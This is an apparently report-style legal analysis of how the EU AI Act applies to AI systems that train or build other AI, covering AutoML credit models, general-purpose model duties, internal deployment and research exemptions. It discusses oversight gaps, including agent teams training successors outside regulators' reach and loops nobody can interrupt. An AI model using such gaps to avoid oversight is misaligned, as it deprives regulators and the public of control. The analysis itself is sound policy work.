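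Two of the eight areas come close to AI development. One is critical infrastructure, which includes the data centres where companies train models. It covers only safety components, which the European Commission takes to mean systems that directly protect people or property from physical harm, and only applies to operators that a member state has identified as critical. Under this reading, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while one that predicts network load is not. AlphaEvolve, which found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres, did work of the second kind.

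The employment area could cover a research agent if its provider intended it to evaluate the engineers it worked with. The agent would then be high-risk because it evaluates workers, whether or not it also trains models.

### Intended purpose, and the exemption

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for it, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission explains that the amount of human involvement doesn't matter at this step, because adding a supervisor does not change what a system is for.

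The high-risk class therefore does not depend on how far a company has automated AI development. A team of agents that trained its own successor without human supervision would be no more likely to fall under Annex III than a tuning tool whose operator approved every step.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do match a use in Annex III. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
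- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. No system qualifies if it does *profiling*, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, reliability, health or similar traits.

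Most AI-building systems have no need of this exemption, because they do not match a use in Annex III in the first place.

### The lender's credit model

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The loan-default model that the lender's analysts built with an AutoML service is therefore high-risk if the lender uses it to decide on ordinary consumer loans. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because predicting whether a person will repay is profiling.

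The classification would depend on the model's purpose. The European Commission would not class a model as high risk if it assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and accounts, or if it is meant solely for travel loans, which the Commission does not consider an essential service.

The lender is the provider of the credit model, even though it never sells the model and an outside firm's software designed it. A company can put a system into service by using it in its own business, and the definition of a provider covers a company that has a system developed for it.

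### The service that tuned it

The AutoML service has a different purpose, which is to build prediction models of any kind. One customer may use it to predict loan defaults and another to predict which machines will break down. The service builds the model that evaluates loan applicants but does not evaluate them itself, so it is normally not high-risk.

The best support for this reading is *Recital 88* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It describes companies that supply AI systems, tools and services to the provider of a high-risk system for purposes that include "model training, model retraining, model testing and evaluation". That list fairly describes what an AI-building system does. These suppliers should help the provider comply, according to the recital, which doesn't treat their tools as high-risk in their own right.

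The draft guidelines contain no example of AutoML, but several of their examples follow similar reasoning:

- A bank may use AI to simulate how customers would react to new prices. Although later systems may use the results, the European Commission places the simulation at "an earlier step in the value chain" and outside the credit-scoring entry.
- A bank's AI system for calculating its capital requirements is not high-risk merely because the credit-scoring system takes its output as an input.
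- A simulator that trains emergency crews is not high-risk, even though the experience gained there is valuable for developing an AI system that would be.

The simulator is the closest of the three to AI development, but its main purpose is to train people. These examples show that a tool is not always high-risk just because it feeds into a high-risk system. They don't settle whether a tool is high-risk when its sole purpose is to design such a system.

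The high-risk duties apply to the credit model that the lender puts into service, not to the candidates that the tuning service discards. Similarly, when a bank changes an approved capital model in a test environment, the Commission does not consider the altered system to be in service until the bank has approval for the change.

### What the lender must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical requirements, which the table applies to the lender. Its last column gives examples of what the lender might need to learn from the service's supplier, although the Act doesn't itemise them this way.

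| Article | What the lender must do | What it may need from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Known ways in which the service fails |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | How the service splits records and fills gaps |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before launch | Which designs the service tried and how it chose |
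| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Usually nothing |
| 13 | Provide instructions that include accuracy and limits | How the service calculated accuracy |
| 14 | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Which inputs have most effect on a score |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Results on records that the service never used |

These requirements affect the AI-building system indirectly. Suppose the service puts records from the same borrower in both the training and test data, so that the reported accuracy is too high. The lender is responsible for the error because it is the provider of the credit model. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to describe any outside tools the provider used in development and how it used them, so an authority could see that an AI system had designed the model.

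The lender must also run a quality management system and carry out a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the model meets the requirements. It can do this assessment itself, because only biometric systems among those in Annex III may need an outside body. The lender then registers the model in the EU database, monitors it in use and reports serious incidents. Smuha notes that the lender must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because the model scores people's credit.

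A substantial change to the model requires a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A lender that reruns the tuning service every month could perhaps use this exemption, but only if it had set out in advance what the service might change. An open-ended instruction to find a better model would be hard to fit within it.

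A provider that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lender with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices.

### What the supplier owes the lender

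The supplier of the AutoML service still has a duty under Article 25, which divides responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for use in it must make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*, paragraph 4).

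For the lender, this could mean access to records of each tuning run and a description of the service's known weaknesses. The supplier does not have to put the service through a conformity assessment, register it as high-risk or report its faults to an authority. If the service makes the same mistake for a thousand customers, each has to find it in its own model or hear about it from the supplier.

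Suppliers of free, open-source tools do not have to make such an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A lender that tuned its model with an open-source library would have to produce the same documentation but would have no right to the developers' help.

A different part of Article 25 would apply if the lender skipped the tuning service and asked a general-purpose assistant to score applicants directly. The lender would be changing the assistant's purpose and, if the assistant was not already high-risk, would become the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It could avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

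The AutoML case is different because the lender uses the service as its supplier intended. The credit model is a new system with its own purpose, and building it does not change the purpose of the tuning service.

Suppliers now have a stronger reason to cooperate, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds breaches of these cooperation duties to those that can lead to the €15 million or 3% fine (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

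### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

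A system already in service when the new date arrives can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that put its credit model into service in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting the new duties. If the lender later let an AutoML service redesign the model, the duties could begin to apply to the model, even though the AutoML service is not itself high-risk.

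### When a builder is a safety component

An AI-building system could also be classed as high risk through Annex I, as a safety component. A safety component is a part of a product, or of another AI system, that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure could endanger them.

The 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation, convenience and similar purposes unrelated to safety. The exclusion would cover much automated tuning, but it doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

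Now suppose that the manufacturer uses a second AI system to retrain the combustion model. Whether the second system is high-risk depends on where it works:

- If it trains the model at the factory and never becomes part of the appliance, it is a development tool. The Commission treats a safety component as something that is, or will be, part of the product.
- If it ships with the appliance and keeps retraining the model in customers' homes, it is part of the product. When bad retraining could make the burner dangerous, the retraining system is a safety component as well.

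The system that retrains in the home would be high-risk if the law on gas appliances also required an outside body to assess the appliance. It could still be high-risk if supplied as a remote service, because the Commission includes such services, along with updates and add-ons. The factory tool might not be high-risk even if it put the same fault into every appliance.

AI that evaluates other AI can qualify more directly, because the Commission treats supervising a system that performs a safety function as a safety function itself. For example, an AI system that monitors a medical device's dosing model and stops it when the doses look wrong would probably meet the test.

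A system that monitors research agents inside an AI company might also fit the definition of a safety component, since the definition covers components of AI systems. That alone would not make it high-risk, because Article 6(1) requires a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, and those laws do not cover language models as such.

### The answer, and where lawyers could disagree

AI-building systems are not on the list. An AI system, however capable or independent, is not high-risk merely because it designs, trains or evaluates another one. It becomes high-risk only if it also has a use listed in Annex III or meets the conditions for a regulated product. Lawyers could still disagree about systems with several purposes, and about where one system ends and another begins.

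General-purpose agents raise the first problem. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses too. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this "may set a high bar", since many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

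On this reading, a general agent used to train models could be high-risk because its provider also promotes it for screening job applicants, not because of its work on AI.

A provider could object that the Commission's draft stretches the definition of intended purpose. The Act separates intended purpose from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, but the draft comes close to treating a use as intended because it is feasible and foreseeable. The objection is strong for a provider that says little about high-risk uses, but weak for one that advertises them.

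Under the same rule, an authority could argue that an AutoML supplier intends its service for credit scoring if the supplier advertises better credit scores in its brochure. The supplier could reply that building a scoring model is a different task from scoring an applicant. That is a good reply if the service only delivers a finished model, but it fails if the service also runs the model and returns scores for real applicants, because the supplier is then offering a credit-scoring system.

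It can also be hard to tell whether the tuning service and the credit model are one system or two. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It also applies this test to groups of AI agents, so that providers cannot escape the rules by splitting a system into parts. A component is not part of the combined system if it is separable, enters service independently and does not "contribute to a high-risk purpose".

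A service that tunes a credit model once, months before the first applicant applies, seems separate from credit scoring in time and function. An authority could still say that the service contributes to credit scoring, because the design it selects affects every later score. But that reading would cover almost any development tool, which is hard to reconcile with the separate role that Recital 88 gives to suppliers of training and testing tools.

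An authority has a much stronger case for treating the tuning service and the credit model as one system if the service stays connected to the model and adjusts it every night using new applications. The service then changes the rules that the model applies the next morning. If an authority did treat them as one system, the exemption would not cover the tuning service, because the combined system profiles applicants.

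## Do the EU's other rules already cover AI that trains AI?

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, and building AI is not one of the listed uses. The Act also has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that these rules apply to the model itself, however people use it. They could therefore cover a model that trains other models without any change to the high-risk list.

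### A class for the most capable models

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

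Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. ZGCM-1 has 7.39 billion weights and was trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens, which took about $2.1\times10^{23}$ operations, so it would probably count. The small controller that designed image networks for Zoph and Le would not count, nor would an AutoML service that can only tune prediction models.

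The heaviest duties apply to a smaller class, *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A model can enter this class in two ways:

- It has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 50 times as many as ZGCM-1 needed.
- The Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models.

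Some of the work that AI-building systems do counts towards the threshold. Under Recital 111, training computation includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token it writes. If a model that uses 200 billion weights per token wrote a trillion tokens to train a student the size of ZGCM-1, it would use about $4\times10^{23}$ operations, nearly twice as many as the student's training. Recital 111 does not mention the computation that agents use to plan experiments or to produce designs they later discard.

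Like any limit based on computing power, the threshold will cover fewer models of a given ability as software improves. A 30-fold gain in efficiency, for example, would cut a training run of $6\times10^{25}$ operations to $2\times10^{24}$, too few for the presumption to apply. A model from the smaller run would still belong to the class if it was among the most advanced of its time, but someone would have to show that. The Commission can also change the threshold.

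Designation is more flexible. The criteria in Annex XIII include a model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. The European Commission said in preliminary remarks on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It also accepts that a model below the threshold can pose systemic risks because of its "scaffolding", the software around it. The Commission could therefore designate such a model if it ran a team of research agents unusually well. However, the number of users would count against designation if only the developer's staff used the model.

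### Duties, and who enforces them

Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises:

- Evaluate the model with standardised methods, including tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
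- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Companies plan their use of chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. The AI Office could therefore learn of a successor model before it has been trained.

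These duties last for the model's whole *lifecycle*, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run and includes all later development by the same provider. If a company's agents keep retraining one of its models, it remains the same model with the same duties, but a successor that they train from scratch is a new model.

A company that modifies another company's model rarely takes on any duties. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A customer that had an agent retrain a purchased model to answer legal questions would normally use far less than that. The original provider might not know about the retraining, and the customer would not have to assess the retrained model's systemic risk.

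The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same limits as for high-risk systems.

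So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### Where the rules mention AI development

Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists dangers that international work on AI had identified, including models that copy themselves and models "training other models". The recital does not explain why training other models is dangerous or how much of it would be too much.

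The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more specific. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, so companies that sign the Code have to evaluate their models for this capability. Under Measure 7.1, a company's report on a model must describe how the company has used it and expects to use it, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. Under Measure 7.3, the company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

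A company that answered these questions fully would have to tell the AI Office that it was using one model to build another. But both measures call for descriptions, not the kind of figures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues want regulators to collect, such as how many high-stakes decisions AI makes.

These texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | What it adds on AI that trains AI |
|---|---|---|
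| Articles 51 to 55 | Binding | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development |
| Recital 110 | Helps to interpret the articles | Training other models as an example of such a risk |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluation of research automation, and reports on models used to build models |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | Examples of internal use that brings a model under the rules |

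Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with Article 55. A company that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The company could choose different tests for research automation, but it would struggle to justify ignoring the subject, because Recital 110 mentions it.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the whole approach. One objection is that the Act leaves companies to decide much of what counts as a systemic risk. Another is that it treats systemic risk as a property of models, while the harm often comes from systems, which may escape proper oversight unless they are on the high-risk list.

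AI-building systems illustrate Carey's second objection well. The same model is much more dangerous with write access to a laboratory's training code than in a chat window, yet a company takes on no separate duties when it grants that access. The objection is weaker for companies that follow the Code, because they have to report how they use their models. Recital 110 also treats autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect systemic risk, so a careful assessment of the model should cover them.

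### Models that stay inside the company

All these duties depend on the Act applying, and it is uncertain whether it covers *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that made it. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined rules on advanced AI in the EU and the United States and found that their unclear scope could leave internal systems unregulated.

The most capable models are often internal. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

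The European Commission considers that some duties, including notification and assessing systemic risks, apply during development to a model that its developer intends to sell in the EU. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model that a company uses for research and does not plan to release, or has not decided whether to release.

Pistillo, who also led the Apollo Research report on handing AI work over to AI, argues that the Act can reach such a model. The argument runs through the Act's definitions:

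1. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
2. *Putting into service* includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not require it to have outside users.
3. Under *Recital 97*, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
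4. The duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market.

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly secure. They also explain why the lender is the provider of a credit model that it never sells. They would bring a research agent under the Act too, but that adds few duties because the agent is not a high-risk system. The argument extends to the model inside the agent, and so to Article 55, only if step 3 also holds.

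Pistillo supports step 3 by arguing that a model can't do research on its own. It needs chips, access to code, and tools for running experiments, and a company that adds these has built a system. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, is one such system. If step 3 is right, almost any model that does useful research inside a company would count as placed on the market.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company is "placing on the market" a model when it makes the model available to its own staff. The Act defines "placing on the market" as supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU regulation on deforestation defines that last phrase to include use in a trader's own business. But he doubts the argument would succeed, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market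 and putting into service.

### The case against

A developer's lawyers could begin with the sentence that sets the Act's scope, which covers both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems but mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. They could argue that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out for models, since the same sentence includes it for systems.

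The definition of a general-purpose model also helps the developer, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that only trains other models seems to fit this exclusion, in which case it can't be classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk either.

Under Recital 97, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but doesn't address it.

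The next sentence of *Recital 97* states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission reads the two sentences together to mean that a model its provider uses in its own system escapes the rules only if the process is purely internal and not essential for serving others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not have systemic risk. This is the Commission's clearest statement on the question, and it supports coverage of the most capable models more directly than Pistillo's argument does.

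The Commission gave that answer while the Code was still a draft. The guidelines it adopted in July 2025 are less clear. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for serving others or that affect the rights of people in the EU, but this example omits the point about systemic risk. Since the list is only illustrative, the Commission has not changed its position, but a company could cite the omission in its defence.

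The exclusion in the definition is harder to overcome than the carve-out because it is in an article rather than a recital. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles, but it has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override an article. This principle also weakens the argument that internal models are covered, since the rule that treats them as placed on the market appears only in Recital 97.

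Both readings depend on when the period "before" market placement ends. If building a model into a working agent places it on the market, the exclusion ends when staff start using the agent. If it does not, the exclusion can last as long as the company keeps the model in-house. However, Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models whose *sole* purpose is research, development and prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify.

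The better reading seems to be that the rules cover models with systemic risk. This reading gives effect to the word "always" and matches the position of the Commission, which would bring any enforcement action. For smaller models, the carve-out probably applies unless the internal process is essential to a product. Both conclusions are uncertain. Pistillo calls the matter an open question and cites no judgment that decides it, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

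### Scientific research and product research

Even if the Act covers internal use in general, Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

Pistillo interprets this narrowly, to mean that a company must have made the system specifically for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. A coding agent that runs on a general-purpose model sold to the public would normally not qualify. Neither would the Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision for Anthropic. Their project was arguably scientific, but Anthropic had not developed Claude only for science.

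The difficult case is a model that a company trains specifically to do AI research, because the Act never defines the distinction that Recital 25 draws between scientific and "product-oriented" research. Product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system enters service.

To find the boundary, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. He extracts two tests from it, scale and purpose:

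| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Scale in chemicals law | Under one tonne a year, in controlled conditions | A pilot plant or full-scale production |
| Purpose in chemicals law | Experiments and analysis | Developing a product or improving its production |
| Suggested equivalents in AI | Small models trained to have a known flaw, or studies of how a model works inside | Better use of chips, or training methods that fix weaknesses in current products |

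Under these tests, the experiments on hidden preferences for cats and owls would be scientific, because the researchers used small or cheaply trained models to study a phenomenon and nobody meant to sell the results. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini would be product-oriented, as would a team of agents that trains a company's next commercial model. The exemption would therefore not cover the cases that cause the most concern.

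The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Pistillo acknowledges. No rule requires a court to read the AI Act in light of chemicals law. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific. About 3,000 people signed the paper in which one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments reported discovering the Higgs boson, and advanced AI may be most useful to science in projects of that size. A chemical can be weighed against a one-tonne limit, but nobody has proposed an equivalent limit for AI research.

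A test based on purpose is no easier to apply. A general discovery about how neural networks learn may start as science and become the basis of the next product. When staff set the agents to work, they may not know whether the results will be used that way. A company would also have an incentive to describe its research as science.

By contrast, the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If a court applied that interpretation to the AI Act, much of what AI companies do could count as scientific research. Recital 25 of the AI Act is a strong reason not to apply it, because the recital's distinction between scientific and product-oriented research would lose most of its meaning.

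Article 2(6) may also create a loophole, because it exempts "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests that if a company builds such a system around a general-purpose model that it did not develop solely for research, the system might be exempt even though the model is not. But the case for covering an unreleased model depends on the model being part of a system that the company has put into service. The company could therefore argue that if the system is exempt, the Act does not cover the model either.

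### Research before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

Pistillo argues that this is not a complete exemption for AI companies' research, because Article 2(8) covers work done *on* a system, not work done *by* one. When agents train a successor, the exemption covers the successor, which is still in development, but not the agents, which are already in use. The successor loses its exemption once it starts work inside the company, because it has then entered service too.

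This is a sensible way to read the two provisions together, but companies don't always separate testing from use. A growing number of Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, for "provisional internal use and evaluation". It is hard to say when testing ended. A company that wanted to delay its duties could keep describing such use as evaluation.

It is also unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all development, from early experiments to safety training, or only part of it. The European Commission points out that Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, so the exemption cannot be complete for models with systemic risk. The Commission has said it will write guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), including how they apply to research on medicines and medical devices.

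### The coding agent and the team of agents

The table shows how both readings apply to the coding agent that edits a laboratory's training code and to the team of agents that trains a successor. Both are assumed to use a model with systemic risk and, except in the first row, the company is assumed to have no plans to sell it in the EU.

| Case | Do the model duties apply if internal use counts? | Do they apply if it doesn't? |
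|---|---|---|
| Coding agent or team running on a model already sold in the EU | Yes | Yes, because of the sale |
| Coding agent on an unreleased model, used by staff in the EU | Yes | Probably not |
| Team of agents on an unreleased model, used by staff in the EU | Yes, and to the successor once it starts work | No |
| Either of them outside the EU, with results used only there | No | No |
| Either of them outside the EU, with results sent to staff in the EU | Doubtful | No |

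The dispute hardly matters when the agents run on a model that the company already sells in the EU. The model's provider has to assess it throughout its lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to include its use. A provider that followed the Code would have to evaluate the model's ability to automate research, and would have to report that it used the model to build others.

The entry for the coding agent is "probably not" because the meaning of "essential" is uncertain. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes essential for supplying a product. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, so an unreleased version that did this work could well be essential to Anthropic's products. The company could reply that the code would still exist without the model, only later, or that "essential" refers to running the current service,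 not developing future ones. A team of agents is harder to call essential to a product if the successor it trains may never go on sale.

Suppose the team trains a successor from scratch, and the successor replaces the model that runs the team. If internal use counts, the company must notify the Commission when it learns that the successor will pass the threshold, and must assess the successor's systemic risks. It must do the same for the next generation. If internal use does not count, the company could go through ten generations before any of these duties applied. The Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model would have little effect on one that had never been on sale.

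Where a system is used can matter more than either reading. Putting a system into service for one's own use brings it under the Act only if that use is in the EU. Engineers in a Paris office who direct agents running on chips in Texas would probably be using them in the EU. If the engineers were also in Texas, they would not be.

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs research agents abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them in their work. Under Recital 12, output includes content and recommendations, so training code or a report on an experiment would qualify.

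However, Article 2(1)(c) applies only to AI systems. The Article 55 duties apply only to models on the EU market. Under Recital 97, an internal model counts as on the market only when its provider has put the system that contains it into service, and a system for the provider's own use is put into service only if it is used in the EU. The company could therefore accept that the Act covers its agents, for which the Act imposes few duties, and still deny that it covers its model.

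One could argue more broadly that the successor itself is the agents' output, so selling it in the EU would bring the agents under the Act wherever they had worked. But the same reasoning would cover almost every AI tool that foreign companies use to develop software for European customers, and a court would probably want clearer wording in the Act before accepting it.

A company could therefore keep its best model and all its researchers outside the EU and run a closed loop there without any duties under the Act, until it planned to sell one of the successors in the EU. On the Commission's view of the lifecycle, the Act would then cover that successor from the start of its main training run, but not the earlier generations that wrote its training data and graded its answers. A fault in the successor could come from a model that the Act never required anyone to assess.

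## What are the arguments for and against high-risk status?

Lawmakers could close part of that gap by adding AI-building systems to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission consulted companies, researchers, campaign groups and individuals in the summer of 2025, and about a fifth of the 547 replies asked for new or broader entries. Common suggestions included tenant screening, debt collection and AI companions. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) mentions no request to add AI-building systems, but it concentrates on suggestions that several people made, so an individual reply could still have made that request. The Act sets criteria for additions, and one can use them to argue for including AI-building systems.

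### The test for a new entry

Article 7 sets two conditions for adding a system to the high-risk list in Annex III. The provider must intend the system for use in one of the eight areas the annex already covers, and the system must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already listed. AI-building systems fail the first condition because AI development is not one of the eight areas. A lawmaker considering adding it as a ninth area would still want to know whether these systems meet the second condition.

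Article 7(2) gives 11 criteria for comparing the risks. The table applies them to the coding agents and teams of agents that help build advanced models.

| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Building AI, which can serve almost any end | Inconclusive |
| Extent of use | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, by the company's estimate | Met |
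| Data, especially sensitive personal data | Mostly code, experimental results and training text | Mostly not met |
| Autonomy, and people's power to override | Agents work alone for hours, but staff still approve large training runs and releases | Partly met |
| Past harm, or serious concern about future harm | Much documented concern, little evidence of actual harm | Met on concern only |
| Severity, and number of people affected | A fault could reach everyone who uses the successor | Unproven |
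| People's dependence on the outcome | Users can change products, but rarely know how a model was built | Partly met |
| Imbalance of power | The company knows far more than the public about the risk | Partly met |
| Reversibility | A company can delete a model before release, but harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible | Met if harm occurs |
| Benefits | Faster research, including research on safety | Counts against |
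| Protection under existing law | The systemic-risk rules cover some of these models | Counts against, in part |

The criteria give almost the opposite results for an AutoML service. It searches options that people have set, so it has little autonomy, and nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. But when a lender uses it, it processes personal financial records, and loan applicants can't opt out of the scoring model it designs. Several of the criteria suit systems that make decisions about individuals, which most of Annex III covers, but are poorly suited to an agent that mostly handles code and might harm people only through a model it helps to build.

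### Past harm and possible harm

The harm criterion includes serious concern about possible harm, as long as reports or similar documents support it. Such concern is well documented. For example, Pistillo cites an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk".

In practice, the European Commission gives more weight to harm that has already occurred. For its first review of the list, it examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly from media coverage, and set aside those that were only hypothetical. It declined to add AI tools for independent learning partly because it had found no incidents involving them. It acknowledged that therapy chatbots could harm people's mental health, but chose to monitor them rather than add them. The Commission holds that a new entry requires "demonstrable and comparable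 risk", and that neither novelty nor public concern is enough.

This method would probably miss AI-building systems even if they were causing harm. If a research agent wrote flawed training data and the resulting chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, a newspaper would report a failure of the chatbot. Nobody outside the company would know which system had written the data, and the staff might not know either.

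The severity criterion is harder still. Severity counts together with probability, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on the latter. Suppose that software for detecting cheating in exams, which is already on the list, wrongly accuses 10,000 students a year. Suppose also that a hidden fault from an AI-building system would do equally serious harm to 10 million people. The expected number of people harmed is the same if the chance $p$ of such a fault in a given year satisfies

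$$p\times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000,\qquad\text{so } p=0.1\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real because nobody has measured $p$ for any AI-building system. The Act doesn't require anyone to multiply the two quantities. A lawmaker who thought one catastrophe worse than the same harm spread over many years could class a system as high risk at a lower $p$.

A supporter of high-risk status could reply that nobody measured the risk of the existing entries very carefully either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission. These levels don't match actual risk closely. The Act excludes military AI, while a tool that finds duplicate job applications falls within a listed area, and its provider has to document why it deserves an exemption. The fact that AI-building systems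 aren't listed is therefore poor evidence that they are safe. But this criticism doesn't show how likely they are to cause harm, and adding them to the list without an estimate of that would repeat the mistake.

On the present evidence, the Commission would probably decide to monitor AI-building systems, as it did with therapy chatbots. A legislature, however, can act on a severe but unmeasured risk if it thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the burdens. Whether they do depends on what the duties that come with high-risk status would achieve.

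### What each duty would change

If lawmakers added AI-building systems to the high-risk list, the main technical duties would apply both to a coding agent that edits a laboratory's training code and to a team of agents that trains a successor model.

| Duty | Coding agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The company must identify how the agent could damage training code or weaken safety tests | It must also consider faults that the team could pass to the successor |
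| Data quality | Covers the data used to train the agent | Covers the data the team writes, if the successor becomes a builder too |
| Logs | A record of edits and commands, which many agents already produce | A trail from one generation to the next, if the company keeps it long enough |
| Human oversight | Staff must be able to understand, override and stop the agent | The company could not run a loop that nobody can interrupt |
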